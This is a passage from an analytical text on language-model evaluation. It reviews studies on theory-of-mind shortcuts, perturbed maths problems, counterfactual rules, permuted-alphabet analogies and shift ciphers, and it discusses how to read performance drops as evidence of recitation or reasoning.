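Following a story also involves drawing conclusions from premises. Some of these conclusions require theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. In an example from *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, but the banana is moved away from him, so he is presumably displeased. If he hated bananas, he might be glad, even if the rest of the story stayed the same.

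A model can sometimes answer questions about such stories without considering anyone's state of mind. Zhong and colleagues searched eight popular datasets for these shortcuts and found them in four. One of these, Hi-ToM, asks nested questions, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks an object is. A model can answer the most deeply nested questions correctly 99 percent of the time by giving the object's location at the moment the first character named in the question leaves the scene.

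Training on stories with shortcuts can make a model worse on other tests. After fine-tuning (further training on examples with their answers), a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters improved from 62.0 to 95.8 percent on the ExploreToM dataset, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6 to 34.2 percent.

For their main experiments, Zhong and colleagues used datasets in which they had found no shortcuts. They fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen model to give the right answers directly. They trained another copy by reinforcement learning, letting it reason in writing before answering and rewarding it for right answers in the required format. They then used GPT-5 to identify the words each answer depended on and change them so that the right answer flipped. The table shows percent accuracy on OpenToM, a set of narratives, and ToMATO, a set of conversations.

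| Model | OpenToM: original | OpenToM: edited | Drop | ToMATO: original | ToMATO: edited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.00 | 46.00 | −1.00 | 69.00 | 68.00 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned | 83.14 | 66.00 | 17.14 | 87.92 | 73.80 | 14.12 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.14 | 81.24 | 7.90 | 90.00 | 85.33 | 4.67 |

The edits lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy about twice as much as that of the model trained with reinforcement learning on OpenToM, and three times as much on ToMATO. Fine-tuning on ToMATO raised accuracy by about 19 points on the original conversations but by only 6 on the edited ones, while reinforcement learning raised it by 21 and 17 points. Most of the fine-tuned model's gain on ToMATO was therefore limited to the original conversations, which is close to recitation.

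The untrained model's scores barely dropped, but on OpenToM this may be because its answers didn't depend on the edited words. Such a model gives the same answer to both versions of a story and gets at most one of them right, so its two scores can't add up to more than 100 percent. The untrained model's two scores on OpenToM add up to 91 percent.

Zhong and colleagues use the same idea to calculate how often a model must have changed its answer correctly. If *a* is its accuracy on the originals and *c* its accuracy on the edited versions, both as fractions, then among the stories it got right originally, the share it also got right after editing is at least

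(*a* + *c* − 1)/*a*

The fine-tuned model got 34 percent of the edited OpenToM stories wrong. Even if it had got the original versions of all these stories right, it would still have got both versions right for 49 percent of the stories, which is 59 percent of those it originally got right. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the minimum is 79 percent of the stories it originally got right.

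Only the model trained by reinforcement learning reasoned in writing before it answered, so this comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone made the difference. Zhong and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning to answer without written reasoning. It scored 78.7 percent on the original OpenToM stories, lower than the fine-tuned model, so the reasoning probably accounts for much of the advantage. They chose not to fine-tune on worked reasoning because collecting it would have required more human effort or a stronger model. They also found that most of the remaining errors of the model trained by reinforcement learning came from edits that left the right answer unclear.

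### Familiar mathematics problems

Many mathematics problems circulate widely enough for a model to remember how to solve them. For example, a frog sits at the bottom of a 10-metre well. It climbs 3 metres each day and slips back 2 metres each night. On which day does it get out? The answer is day 8, because the frog starts that day 7 metres up and climbs the last 3. People may be tempted to answer day 10 because the frog gains a net 1 metre per day. The answer can also be found by subtracting one day's climb from the depth, dividing by the net gain per day and adding 1, which gives (10 − 3)/(3 − 2) + 1 = 8.

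Different edits to this problem require different responses:

| Edit | Right answer | Does the formula still work? |
|---|---|---|
| The frog becomes a snail | Day 8 | Yes |
| The well is also 2 metres wide | Day 8 | Yes |
| The well is 12 metres deep | Day 10 | Yes |
| The frog slips back 3 metres each night | Never | No, it divides by zero |

A model that has memorised the answer may fail on the third edit, but one that has memorised the formula should fail only on the last one.

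In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates so they could vary the names and numbers. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did, although strong models such as GPT-4o lost very little. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65 percent. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, since the small ones still count, but some models subtracted five.

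A model that makes this kind of mistake fails to treat the remark as irrelevant. It isn't reciting the original solution, because that would give the right answer.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the last row of the table. It starts from 279 difficult competition problems and makes two versions of each, one that can still be solved by the original method and one that needs a new method. On the versions that need a new method, accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points for the reasoning model o1-mini and by 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. However, the new method may also be longer or less obvious. Some of the drop would then be due to difficulty, and even a model that had never seen the original problems might do worse on the edited ones.

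Difficult calculations are a less likely explanation for failures on RoR-Bench, because the models tested can solve far harder problems. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which changes a phrase in elementary-school problems. It reported that leading models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, could lose 60 percent of their performance.

### Rules that contradict known facts

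Ordinary tests use new problems but keep the rules the same. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems. It scored 74.04 percent on the test problems, while a copy trained on the test problems themselves scored 74.00 percent. If seeing the test in advance makes no difference, then doing well on unseen problems of the same kind isn't strong evidence that a model has learned something more general.

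Chen and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro find a rule that a MATH problem relied on, replace it with a stated rule that contradicts it, and work out a new solution. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8 percent on ordinary problems and 41.2 percent on the altered ones, while a 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2 percent and 36.0 percent.

They print three examples of failures:

| Stated rule | Problem | Expected answer | Model's answer |
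|---|---|---|---|
| Add and subtract before multiplying and dividing | (3*x* − 2)/(*x* − 2), with *x* = 0 | 3 | 1 |
| To count a number's divisors, add certain factors instead of multiplying them | Number of divisors of 12 | 5 | 6 |
| Average speed is time divided by distance | 120 km in 2 hours | 1/60 | 60 |

The first rule resembles a new number base, because the order of operations is also a convention. In the numerator, we now subtract first and get 3 × (0 − 2) = −6. The denominator is −2, so the correct answer is 3. The model multiplied first as usual, got −2 for the numerator and answered 1.

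The usual way to count the divisors of 12 is to write it as 2² × 3¹, add 1 to each exponent and multiply the results, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. The second rule adds the results instead, which gives 5. But six whole numbers divide 12 (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12) whatever the rule, so the problem gives "number of divisors" a new meaning. A model that answers 6 is correct under the usual meaning.

The rule about speed has a similar problem. Time divided by distance is larger for slower cars, so it measures slowness. The expected answer, 1/60 km/h, is also in the wrong unit, because 2 hours divided by 120 km is 1/60 of an hour per kilometre. Someone who understands what speed depends on might well object to the question.

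Chen and colleagues had three doctoral students judge a sample of 50 altered problems. The students rated about 93 percent as unambiguous and 95 percent as solvable. If the sample is representative, flawed problems can explain only a small part of the 34-point drop. But the students did not check whether Gemini's solutions were right, and the wrong unit suggests that this was needed too.

Chen and colleagues call the failure with the order of operations "definitive evidence" that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning flexibly. That claim is too strong. They counted an answer as right only if the model had applied the new rule, and the larger model got about two fifths of the problems right. The results don't show that reinforcement learning made the models rigid, because there are no scores on the altered problems from before this training. They also don't show how often the wrong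 answers were the ones that the old rule would give, which would help to separate recitation from ordinary mistakes.

Both Qwen2.5 models are small and date from 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from 2025, wrote solutions that followed the new rules, so it could apparently work with them, at least when it had invented them itself.

### Did the model think it was a misprint?

A model might also give the old answer because it treats the changed premise as a mistake. People make mistakes when they write questions, and a helpful reader often answers the question they meant to ask. Someone who writes that speed is time divided by distance has probably swapped two words, and a model that replies "60 km/h" may have detected the slip and corrected it. Its error would then be about what the questioner wanted, not about whether the rule affects the answer, so a drop in performance caused this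 way would not show a lack of understanding.

How likely this is depends on how the prompt introduces the change. If the frog slips back 3 metres a night and nothing suggests that this is deliberate, a misprint is a reasonable guess, since few people would set a puzzle in which the frog never gets out. Small, unannounced changes to well-known problems, like those in RoR-Bench, could also be read as misprints.

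Wu and colleagues told the models to assume no other world knowledge, which made it much less plausible that an altered premise was a misprint. Chen and colleagues also announced their altered rules, for example by writing that average speed works differently "in this reality". A model could still treat such a question as confused, but only by disregarding an explicit instruction.

A reader has even less reason to suspect a mistake in the edited stories, because a character who dislikes bananas is as ordinary as one who loves them. The fine-tuned model still lost 14 to 17 points on these stories. The edited problems in *MATH-Perturb* are also normal competition problems, and someone who had never seen the originals would have no reason to question them. Suspected misprints may explain some of the failures on strange premises, but they can't explain these drops.

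A similar excuse applies to miscounting the kiwis. School problems rarely mention a number for no reason, so a pupil might conclude that the five small kiwis must matter somehow. That would be a reasonable inference about how people write exercises, but the count would still be wrong.

A model's written reasoning can help decide between these explanations. If it includes a statement that the questioner presumably meant distance divided by time, the model detected the new rule and overrode it. In the three failures that Chen and colleagues print, the model uses the old rule without mentioning the new one, which looks more like habit. But they summarise the model's reasoning instead of quoting it in full, and written reasoning can omit some of what influenced the answer.

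Asking for two answers, one under the stated rule and one under the usual rule, would be more reliable. A model that answers 1/60 and 60 can tell the rules apart, however it interprets the question, while one that answers 60 both times has not applied the new rule even when asked to contrast it with the old one. Researchers could also include questions with real misprints and ask the model to point them out, which would show whether it can distinguish an error from a deliberate change.

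## The dispute over analogies in permuted alphabets

In one published exchange, both sides accept that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did badly on certain puzzles that used an alphabet in an unfamiliar order, but they disagree about why. One side attributes the poor results to a lack of general reasoning, and the other to difficulty with counting.

The puzzles are letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced in the 1980s. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people answer ijl, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The answer ijd is also defensible, since it follows the rule "replace the last letter with d", but researchers mark ijl as correct.

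### GPT-3 against students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, gave such puzzles to GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and to 57 undergraduates. They used six kinds of change:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | abcd → abcde |
| Move the last letter forward | abcd → abce |
| Move the first letter back | bcde → acde |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcde → abcde |
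| Fix the sequence | abcwe → abcde |
| Sort the letters | adcbe → abcde |

They made some puzzles harder by adding differences, which they call generalizations, between the example and the new string. For instance, if abcd changes to abce, the solver might have to make the corresponding change to iijjkkll, where every letter is doubled.

Overall, GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students' (95 percent confidence interval 1.34 to 2.31). At that ratio, if the students had solved half the puzzles, GPT-3 would have solved about 64 percent. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same kinds of puzzle. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without direct training, although its scores depended somewhat on the format of the question.

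### A shuffled alphabet and a larger step

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, a reply that first circulated in 2023, objected that letter-string puzzles appear on many web pages, so GPT-3 may have trained on some. They therefore told GPT-3 to use this alphabet:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

They also increased the step from one letter to two. In one of their puzzles, xylk changes to xylb, and the solver has to change tnjr in the same way:

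1. Compare xylk with xylb. Only the last letter changes, from k to b.
2. Find k in the new alphabet. The next letters are w and b, so the change is two places forward.
3. Find r in the new alphabet. The next letters are q and a.
4. Replace r with a, which gives tnja.

A solver who worked out the step correctly but then moved r two places forward in the ordinary alphabet would answer tnjt.

The 121 students tested did about as well on these altered puzzles as on the original ones. GPT-3 got less than 10 percent right on four of the six kinds of change. It kept up with the students only when it had to remove a repeated letter or sort the letters, and neither task requires a letter that isn't already in the string. GPT-3 also did worse on most kinds of change when the step was two letters in the ordinary alphabet, so the shuffled order can't have caused the whole drop.

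Hodel and West had shown their GPT-3 results to Webb before testing any people. Webb expected people to find the altered puzzles much harder too, but the students' scores contradicted this. Hodel and West don't think a comparison with people can show whether a model reasons by analogy. They point out that adults would probably outscore children on these puzzles, and we wouldn't conclude that children can't reason by analogy. They used the students' scores only to check that the puzzles were reasonable.

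Their comprehension check was lenient, because a model that often misread the alphabet could pass it. They tested GPT-3 on the shuffled alphabet with a step of one, and counted it as passing because it kept at least 30 percent of its original accuracy on all but one kind of change.

### Moving two letters or twenty

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, kept the step at one letter and varied how far the alphabet differed from the usual one. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and made seven alphabets and 420 puzzles for each number of letters moved. They wrote another 420 puzzles for the ordinary alphabet, and also made alphabets out of symbols. Their expanded study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), added harder puzzles and had 263 human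 participants. The table gives the percentage of right answers across all alphabets, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Generalizations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.4 (73.4–77.3) | 48.8 (46.7–50.9) | 35.0 (33.0–37.0) | 45.2 (43.1–47.3) |
| 1 | 35.8 (32.9–38.6) | 33.3 (31.3–35.3) | 17.5 (16.1–19.0) | 27.1 (25.3–28.8) |
| 2 | 31.7 (27.7–35.8) | 19.4 (17.9–21.0) | 13.1 (11.7–14.4) | 21.9 (20.2–23.5) |
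| 3 | 26.0 (22.2–29.8) | 16.0 (14.5–17.4) | 7.8 (6.7–8.8) | 19.5 (17.9–21.0) |

These averages combine ordinary and altered alphabets, so they don't show how much accuracy dropped when the alphabet was altered. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed roughly level as more letters moved, while the models' accuracy fell, and the models' accuracy fell sharply again with symbols. On the hardest puzzles, people and models did poorly with every alphabet, so their accuracy had little room to drop.

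The mix of puzzles also differs between columns. Symbol puzzles made up about 14 percent of the simplest puzzles that people solved but 2 percent of those that the models solved. This difference favours the models. On puzzles with one generalization, GPT-3 appears to come close to people, but its score leaves out the symbol puzzles, on which people did badly.

Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better on the simplest puzzles than the students in the original study, even with the ordinary alphabet. They also beat the GPT models on those puzzles, so GPT-3's original advantage depended partly on which people it was compared with.

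For the comprehension check, the models had to name the letter after or before a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99 percent of the time in every alphabet, and the previous letter at least 93 percent of the time, even for letters that had moved. GPT-3.5 had more trouble with previous letters. When the question involved a moved letter, it got only 49 percent right in alphabets with two moved letters, but 87 percent in those with twenty. The 49 percent figure comes from just 28 questions, but the model may have defaulted to the usual order because the alphabet was almost normal. Misreading the alphabet could explain part of GPT-3.5's poor performance on the puzzles, but very little of GPT-4's.

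### Different kinds of mistake

Lewis and Mitchell also sorted samples of wrong answers, 184 from people and about 160 from each of two models. The examples below are wrong answers to the puzzle in which abcd changes to abce and the solver must change ijkl in the same way. The other columns give percentages of the wrong answers.

| Kind of wrong answer | Example | People | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
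| Fits a different rule | ijke | 38.6 | 5.8 | 22.0 |
| Uses a rule that doesn't fit the example | ijklm | 14.7 | 31.0 | 32.7 |
| Resembles the string but follows no clear rule | ijkq | 34.2 | 55.5 | 42.7 |
| Has nothing to do with the string | zyxb | 12.5 | 7.7 | 2.7 |

Answers that fit a different rule are defensible, and people gave more inventive ones than the models did. If the samples are representative, counting these answers as right would raise people's score on the simplest puzzles from 75 to about 85 percent and GPT-4's from 45 to about 57 percent, so the gap would shrink only from 30 points to about 28.

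Some of the models' mistakes came from using the ordinary alphabet instead of the given one, which is recitation. In other cases, the models reversed the string, repeated it unchanged or added two letters instead of one.

### The counting explanation

Webb and colleagues replied in a 2024 preprint and published a revised version in 2025. They argued that the altered puzzles require the solver to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models are known to be bad at counting. If so, the puzzles test counting as well as analogy.

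To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. On puzzles with Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet, ordinary GPT-4 got 21.7 percent right, while the version with code did about as well as people. When they told the version with code not to use it, its accuracy fell to 22.5 percent. Because the two versions also differed in their prompts and settings, this control was needed to show that using code raised the score.

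GPT-4 also did better when it wrote out its reasoning without code, but still worse than people and than GPT-4 with code. A newly shuffled alphabet gave nearly the same results as the original one, so GPT-4's performance wasn't simply due to having seen Hodel and West's published puzzles in training.

The claim that GPT-4 with code matched people should be treated with some caution, because it rests on only 120 puzzles. In the preprint, Webb and colleagues counted 50 errors, so GPT-4 got 58 percent right, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Its success also varied by kind of puzzle. The table shows how many puzzles of each kind GPT-4 solved with code, out of ten.

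| Change | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Move the last letter forward | 10 | 9 |
| Move the first letter back | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Fix the sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Sort the letters | 3 | 3 |

GPT-4 never fixed a sequence in the intended way, but 16 of its 20 answers fit a different rule. The sorting puzzles also allow more than one rule. In one, xklyw changes to xylkw, which could be the result of sorting the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet or of swapping the second and fourth letters. For hrqaj, sorting gives jrqah and swapping gives haqrj.

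GPT-4 failed in nine of ten attempts to extend a sequence with a step of two. In those nine, it didn't use code to find the step and wrongly applied a step of one. In the tenth, it used code and got the answer right. Webb and colleagues see this as more evidence that counting was the obstacle. But GPT-4 could have used code to count in the nine failed attempts and didn't, so it may have failed to identify that the size of the step mattered.

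### What did the code do?

We can set out the argument for the counting explanation like this:

1. Without code, GPT-4 solves only about a fifth of the altered puzzles.
2. Solving them requires finding the letters' positions by counting.
3. GPT-4 is bad at counting.
4. With code to find the positions, GPT-4 does about as well as people.
5. The code doesn't do any of the reasoning that the puzzles are supposed to test.
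6. Therefore, GPT-4 fails without code because it can't count well, not because it can't reason by analogy.

The experiments support premises 1 and 4, with the reservations above. The critics can reject premises 2 and 5.

Lewis and Mitchell reject premise 2. They say that a solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first, only what "next" and "previous" mean in the given alphabet, and that the alphabet was changed to test this understanding. The worked solution above supports them, since it never uses a position number, though it does involve counting two places along the list.

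GPT-4 could name a letter's neighbours almost perfectly, which also seems to count against premise 2. But a solver must first do the reverse and work out the step between two given letters. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly identified such steps, which ranged from two places back to two places forward, only 10.8 percent of the time. This helps their case, but if each step came up about equally often, GPT-4 must have failed on most pairs of adjacent letters too. That is a problem for their case, because such a failure looks more like not using the new order than like a counting error.

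A printed example helps assess premise 5. GPT-4 is shown qahv changing to qahm and has to change kwbf in the same way. Its code converts the first two strings into the positions 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17 (counting from 0). GPT-4 then writes that the last item moves from 15 to 17 and the others stay the same. It writes more code to add 2 to the position of f and look up the answer, kwbt. Webb and colleagues say that GPT-4 used code only to convert letters into positions, but here the code also makes the change. That isn't a very strong objection, because GPT-4 still worked out the rule and wrote the code itself.

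A more serious problem is that the code turns an unfamiliar alphabet into ordinary numbers. A model that could only handle familiar sequences would fail on qahv and succeed on 12, 13, 14, 15. GPT-4 would therefore improve with code even if the critics' explanation were right.

Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by relating them to familiar ones. Nobody told GPT-4 to convert the letters, and it had to recognise that their order in the list was what mattered. This is a good reason to think GPT-4 had some grasp of the puzzles when it used code. It doesn't explain why GPT-4 couldn't use the order directly without code, as people do.

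### Drops with little or no counting

Lewis and Mitchell's expanded study includes another puzzle from the original paper, the digit matrix, which is a three-by-three grid of digits with one missing. For example, a grid might have a row of 2s, a row of 5s, and a row with two 6s and a gap. The gap is normally at the bottom right. When they put it in a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 47.7 percent, while people's rose from 71.5 to 77.1 percent. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions of a simple grid. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4's accuracy or people's.

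Difficulty with counting doesn't explain this drop well, because moving the gap doesn't change the rules of the grid. The drop might instead come from another side demand of the task. The model only has to continue the text when the gap comes last, but it has to go back and fill in the gap when it comes earlier.

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, tested the counting explanation more directly. They gave short letter-string puzzles to adults, to children aged seven to nine and to four language models. The puzzles used the ordinary alphabet, the Greek alphabet or an invented list of symbols. In one symbol puzzle, \* @ changes to \* %, so ~ $ should change to ~ {. These are the average scores, in percent:

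| | Ordinary | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The children are a useful comparison because they were far from perfect with the ordinary alphabet. Claude 3.5 and Gemma 2 performed about as well as the children there, but only the models got worse when the alphabet changed. The conditions weren't identical, since the models saw Greek letters as words such as "alpha" and had to answer almost at once. The models also got a worked example that the people didn't, which should have helped them.

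Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models to name the letter or symbol one or two places before or after a given one. All the models did worse at two places than at one, which fits the counting explanation. Llama did badly with symbols on both this task and the analogies, so its errors on both could have the same cause. Claude 3.5, however, did about equally well on this task in all three alphabets, although its analogy score fell by 22 points between ordinary letters and symbols. The models also had little trouble naming the previous item but did poorly on analogies that depended on it. Difficulty finding places in the list therefore can't fully explain the models' errors on the analogies.

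None of the models in this dispute is a reasoning model, and Lewis and Mitchell left those for later work. A reasoning model could number the letters in its chain of thought, so it might not need the code that GPT-4 used.

### Removing one cause at a time

The experiments suggest two possible causes of the errors, the size of the step and the unfamiliar order of the letters. GPT-3 did worse with a larger step even in the ordinary alphabet. The GPT models also did worse in unfamiliar alphabets when the step was only one, which requires almost no counting. Converting letters into numbers removes both difficulties, so GPT-4's success with code doesn't show how much each contributed.

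To find out, researchers could add a table to the prompt listing the letters one and two places before and after each letter. The model would no longer have to count, but the alphabet would still be unfamiliar. If GPT-4 then matched human performance without running code, the drop would be due to counting. If it still failed, counting could not be the main cause.

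## What a performance drop shows

GPT-4's failures with shuffled alphabets had at least two possible causes, and its scores alone weren't enough to tell them apart. Any argument that infers a lack of understanding from a drop in performance faces the same problem. Such an argument works only if the drop is real, the model took in the altered condition, the variant is no harder than the default task, and nothing else interferes. It also requires that, under those conditions, a system that grasps what the answers depend on would do about equally well on both versions.

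### Is the drop real?

Scores on a limited number of questions vary by luck. Let *D* be a model's accuracy on the default task and *V* its accuracy on the variant, both as fractions, with *n* questions in each version. If the two sets of questions are independent, the 95 percent margin of error for the drop is about

1.96 √[(*D*(1 − *D*) + *V*(1 − *V*))/*n*]

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 1,000 two-digit sums in each base, so its drop of 59.6 points in base 9 has a margin of error of about 3 points. They used 100 sentences to test unusual word orders. GPT-4's largest drop on that test with chain of thought was 10 points, from 76 to 66 percent. By this formula, the margin of error is 12.5 points, so chance could explain the drop.

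The formula is too conservative when each altered item has a matching original. GPT-4 solved 80 of the 81 original logic problems and 67 of the rewritten ones. At least 13 problems therefore went from right to wrong, and at most one went from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 1 would occur about once in a thousand times. So 81 pairs were enough to show that GPT-4's drop was not just chance.

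Some of the comprehension checks were much smaller. The guitar check had 18 questions per tuning, and a model with a true accuracy of 85 percent would get all 18 right about one time in twenty. The chess check had only eight pieces to place, so Wu and colleagues collected 15 answers about each piece, at a setting that allows little randomness. Fifteen nearly identical answers are little better evidence than one.

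Guessing can also make a drop look smaller than it is. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance *c* of being right. Its score is then *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, so *k* = (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). In the chess task, *c* is 0.5 and GPT-4's score fell from 87.8 to 53.6 percent. On this assumption, the share of openings it could judge fell from 75.6 to 7.2 percent, twice as many percentage points as its score. With 400 openings, a score of 53.6 percent isn't clearly different from guessing.

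### Has the model taken in the condition?

The comprehension check for sums is easier to pass than its scores suggest. In each base, half of the 200 questions used numbers ending in the highest digit and half used numbers ending in 0. Numbers ending in 0 have the same successor in either base, so a model that ignored "base 9" would still get half the questions right. Claude scored 47.5 percent and PaLM-2 scored 53.5 percent, both close to half. Their failures at base-9 addition are very weak evidence about how they carry, because they may have been adding in base 10.

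GPT-4 scored 90 percent, so it got 20 answers wrong. If all 20 were among the 100 questions where the base matters, GPT-4 misapplied the base to one number in five. Misreading could then account for about 20 points of its drop, twice as much as the overall score suggests. That still leaves about 40 points to explain, so this objection succeeds against the evidence from the weaker models but not from GPT-4.

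The check for sums also came in a separate prompt, so we can't use it to tell whether GPT-4 had misread the base in the sums it got wrong. The drawing task avoided this problem by including the check in the same picture. GPT-4 had to add a line at the top and then turn or flip it along with the object, so researchers can look only at the pictures where the line is in the right place.

### Is the variant harder?

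A model with a general method can still do worse on a variant that takes more steps, such as adding two base-9 numbers by converting them to decimal and converting the sum back. Suppose each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, independently of the others. Accuracy is then 0.98³, or 94 percent, on a default task with three steps and 0.98⁸, or 85 percent, on a variant with eight. The extra steps alone lower accuracy by 9 points, without any recitation.

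Extra steps of this kind can't explain GPT-4's drop in base 9. If every step is equally reliable, the altered version must take ln *V*/ln *D* times as many steps as the original. For GPT-4 this is ln 0.386/ln 0.982, so a two-digit sum would have to take about 52 times as many steps in base 9 as in base 10, which is hard to believe. The individual steps must have been less reliable in base 9, and we still need to know why.

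The sums also differed slightly between bases. In the unusual bases, Wu and colleagues used only sums whose answers differ from the base-10 answers. Every base-9 sum therefore has at least one carry, because without one the digits add up as they do in decimal. The base-10 sums had no such restriction, and about 24 percent of two-digit sums in base 10 need no carry. This makes the default task only slightly easier. Even if all of GPT-4's base-10 mistakes were on sums with a carry, it got about 97.6 percent of those sums right, compared with 98.2 percent overall.

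It is often unclear what would count as equal difficulty, and Wu and colleagues doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists. In their melody task, for example, recalling the notes in the usual key and then shifting them makes the altered task longer, but someone who remembers the tune as a pattern of steps along a scale can start it in any key with about the same effort. Wu and colleagues point out that both methods were available and the prompt required neither, so relying on the longer one may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key.

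A performance drop on an altered task is better evidence that a model depends on the usual conditions than that it lacks understanding. A musician who transposes a piece from C major to D flat major by counting up a semitone from each note knows how the notes depend on the key. If the musician sometimes miscounts, the mistakes come from this roundabout method, not from ignorance of the relation. A model's errors on an altered task may likewise show that it is used to the usual conditions without showing that it fails to grasp the relation being tested.

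### Common tasks and probable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared tasks that are much more evenly matched. In *Embers of Autoregression*, they argue that we can predict where a language model will fail by considering what it was trained to do, which is mainly to predict the next word of internet text. They expected models to do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks with only one right answer, where probability shouldn't matter.

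One of their tasks uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. To decode a message, you count back the same number of places. Counting back 12 places is no harder than counting back 13, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decodes a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence is encoded with a shift of 12, it answers "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

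Even this pair isn't perfectly matched. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forward or back leads to the same letter. A model that counts in the wrong direction still gets the right answer with a shift of 13, but not with a shift of 12.

The table gives some of GPT-4's results, in percent. In Pig Latin, a children's game, players move sounds from the start of each word to the end and add a syllable.

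| Task | What varies | Common or probable | Rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into Pig Latin | The version of the rules | 42 | 23 |
| Decode a shift cipher | The decoded message | 51 | 13 |
| Reverse a list of words | The reversed list | 97 | 53 |
| Write in a cipher with a shift of 13 | The original message | 21 | 11 |

The rule changes only in the first row. Reversing a list is the same task whether or not the result is a natural sentence, but GPT-4's accuracy was 44 points lower when the result was not one. So a large drop can occur even when the task's conditions stay the same. If a variant changes the rule and also has less probable answers than the default task, the lower probability may cause part of the drop.

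GPT-4 still reversed 53 percent of the improbable lists correctly, and a long list of words is very unlikely to end up in exactly the right order by luck. It seems more likely that GPT-4 had a general procedure for reversing lists, which more probable sequences of words sometimes disrupted, than that it could reverse lists well only when the result sounded natural. A system with that limitation arguably wouldn't fully grasp reversal, since grasping it includes knowing that the meaning of the words makes no difference.

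We also can't tell what kind of method a model uses from how common a setting is. A model may do better in a common setting because it has stored a procedure that works only there, or because it has had more practice applying a general method there. Wu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their results are trivial because any learner does best on what it has seen most. They reply that an ideal learner would form general abstractions. This explains why a drop is evidence that a model is not an ideal learner, but people are not ideal learners in this sense either, and we still say that they understand many things.

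In the follow-up study *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found weaker effects of task frequency in the reasoning model o1. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent. It also did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the other tasks. But its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable.

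McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list started with the letter *i*, o1 sorted it into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse alphabetical order. When the messages were less probable, o1 did better with the common cipher than with the rare one. On ciphers and acronyms, it also wrote far more reasoning tokens for the rare version, although its accuracy was almost the same on the two versions. On the other three kinds of task, it used about the same number of tokens for both.

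### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, what speakers know about their language, and performance, how they use that knowledge on a particular occasion. Someone who loses track of a sentence with several nested clauses may still know the grammar. Wu and colleagues suggest that people likewise have the competence to adapt to altered tasks, but may need a sufficient "execution budget", such as time to reason and revise, before that competence shows in their answers.

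A defender of the models can ask for the same allowance. Wu and colleagues concede that their tests may not have given the models a large enough budget. They reply that solved examples can be thought of as increasing it, and that a sizeable gap remained even with 16 examples. This reply isn't very convincing, because a solved sum mainly shows a model what to do, while a larger budget would give it more room to write out the working, check it or try again.

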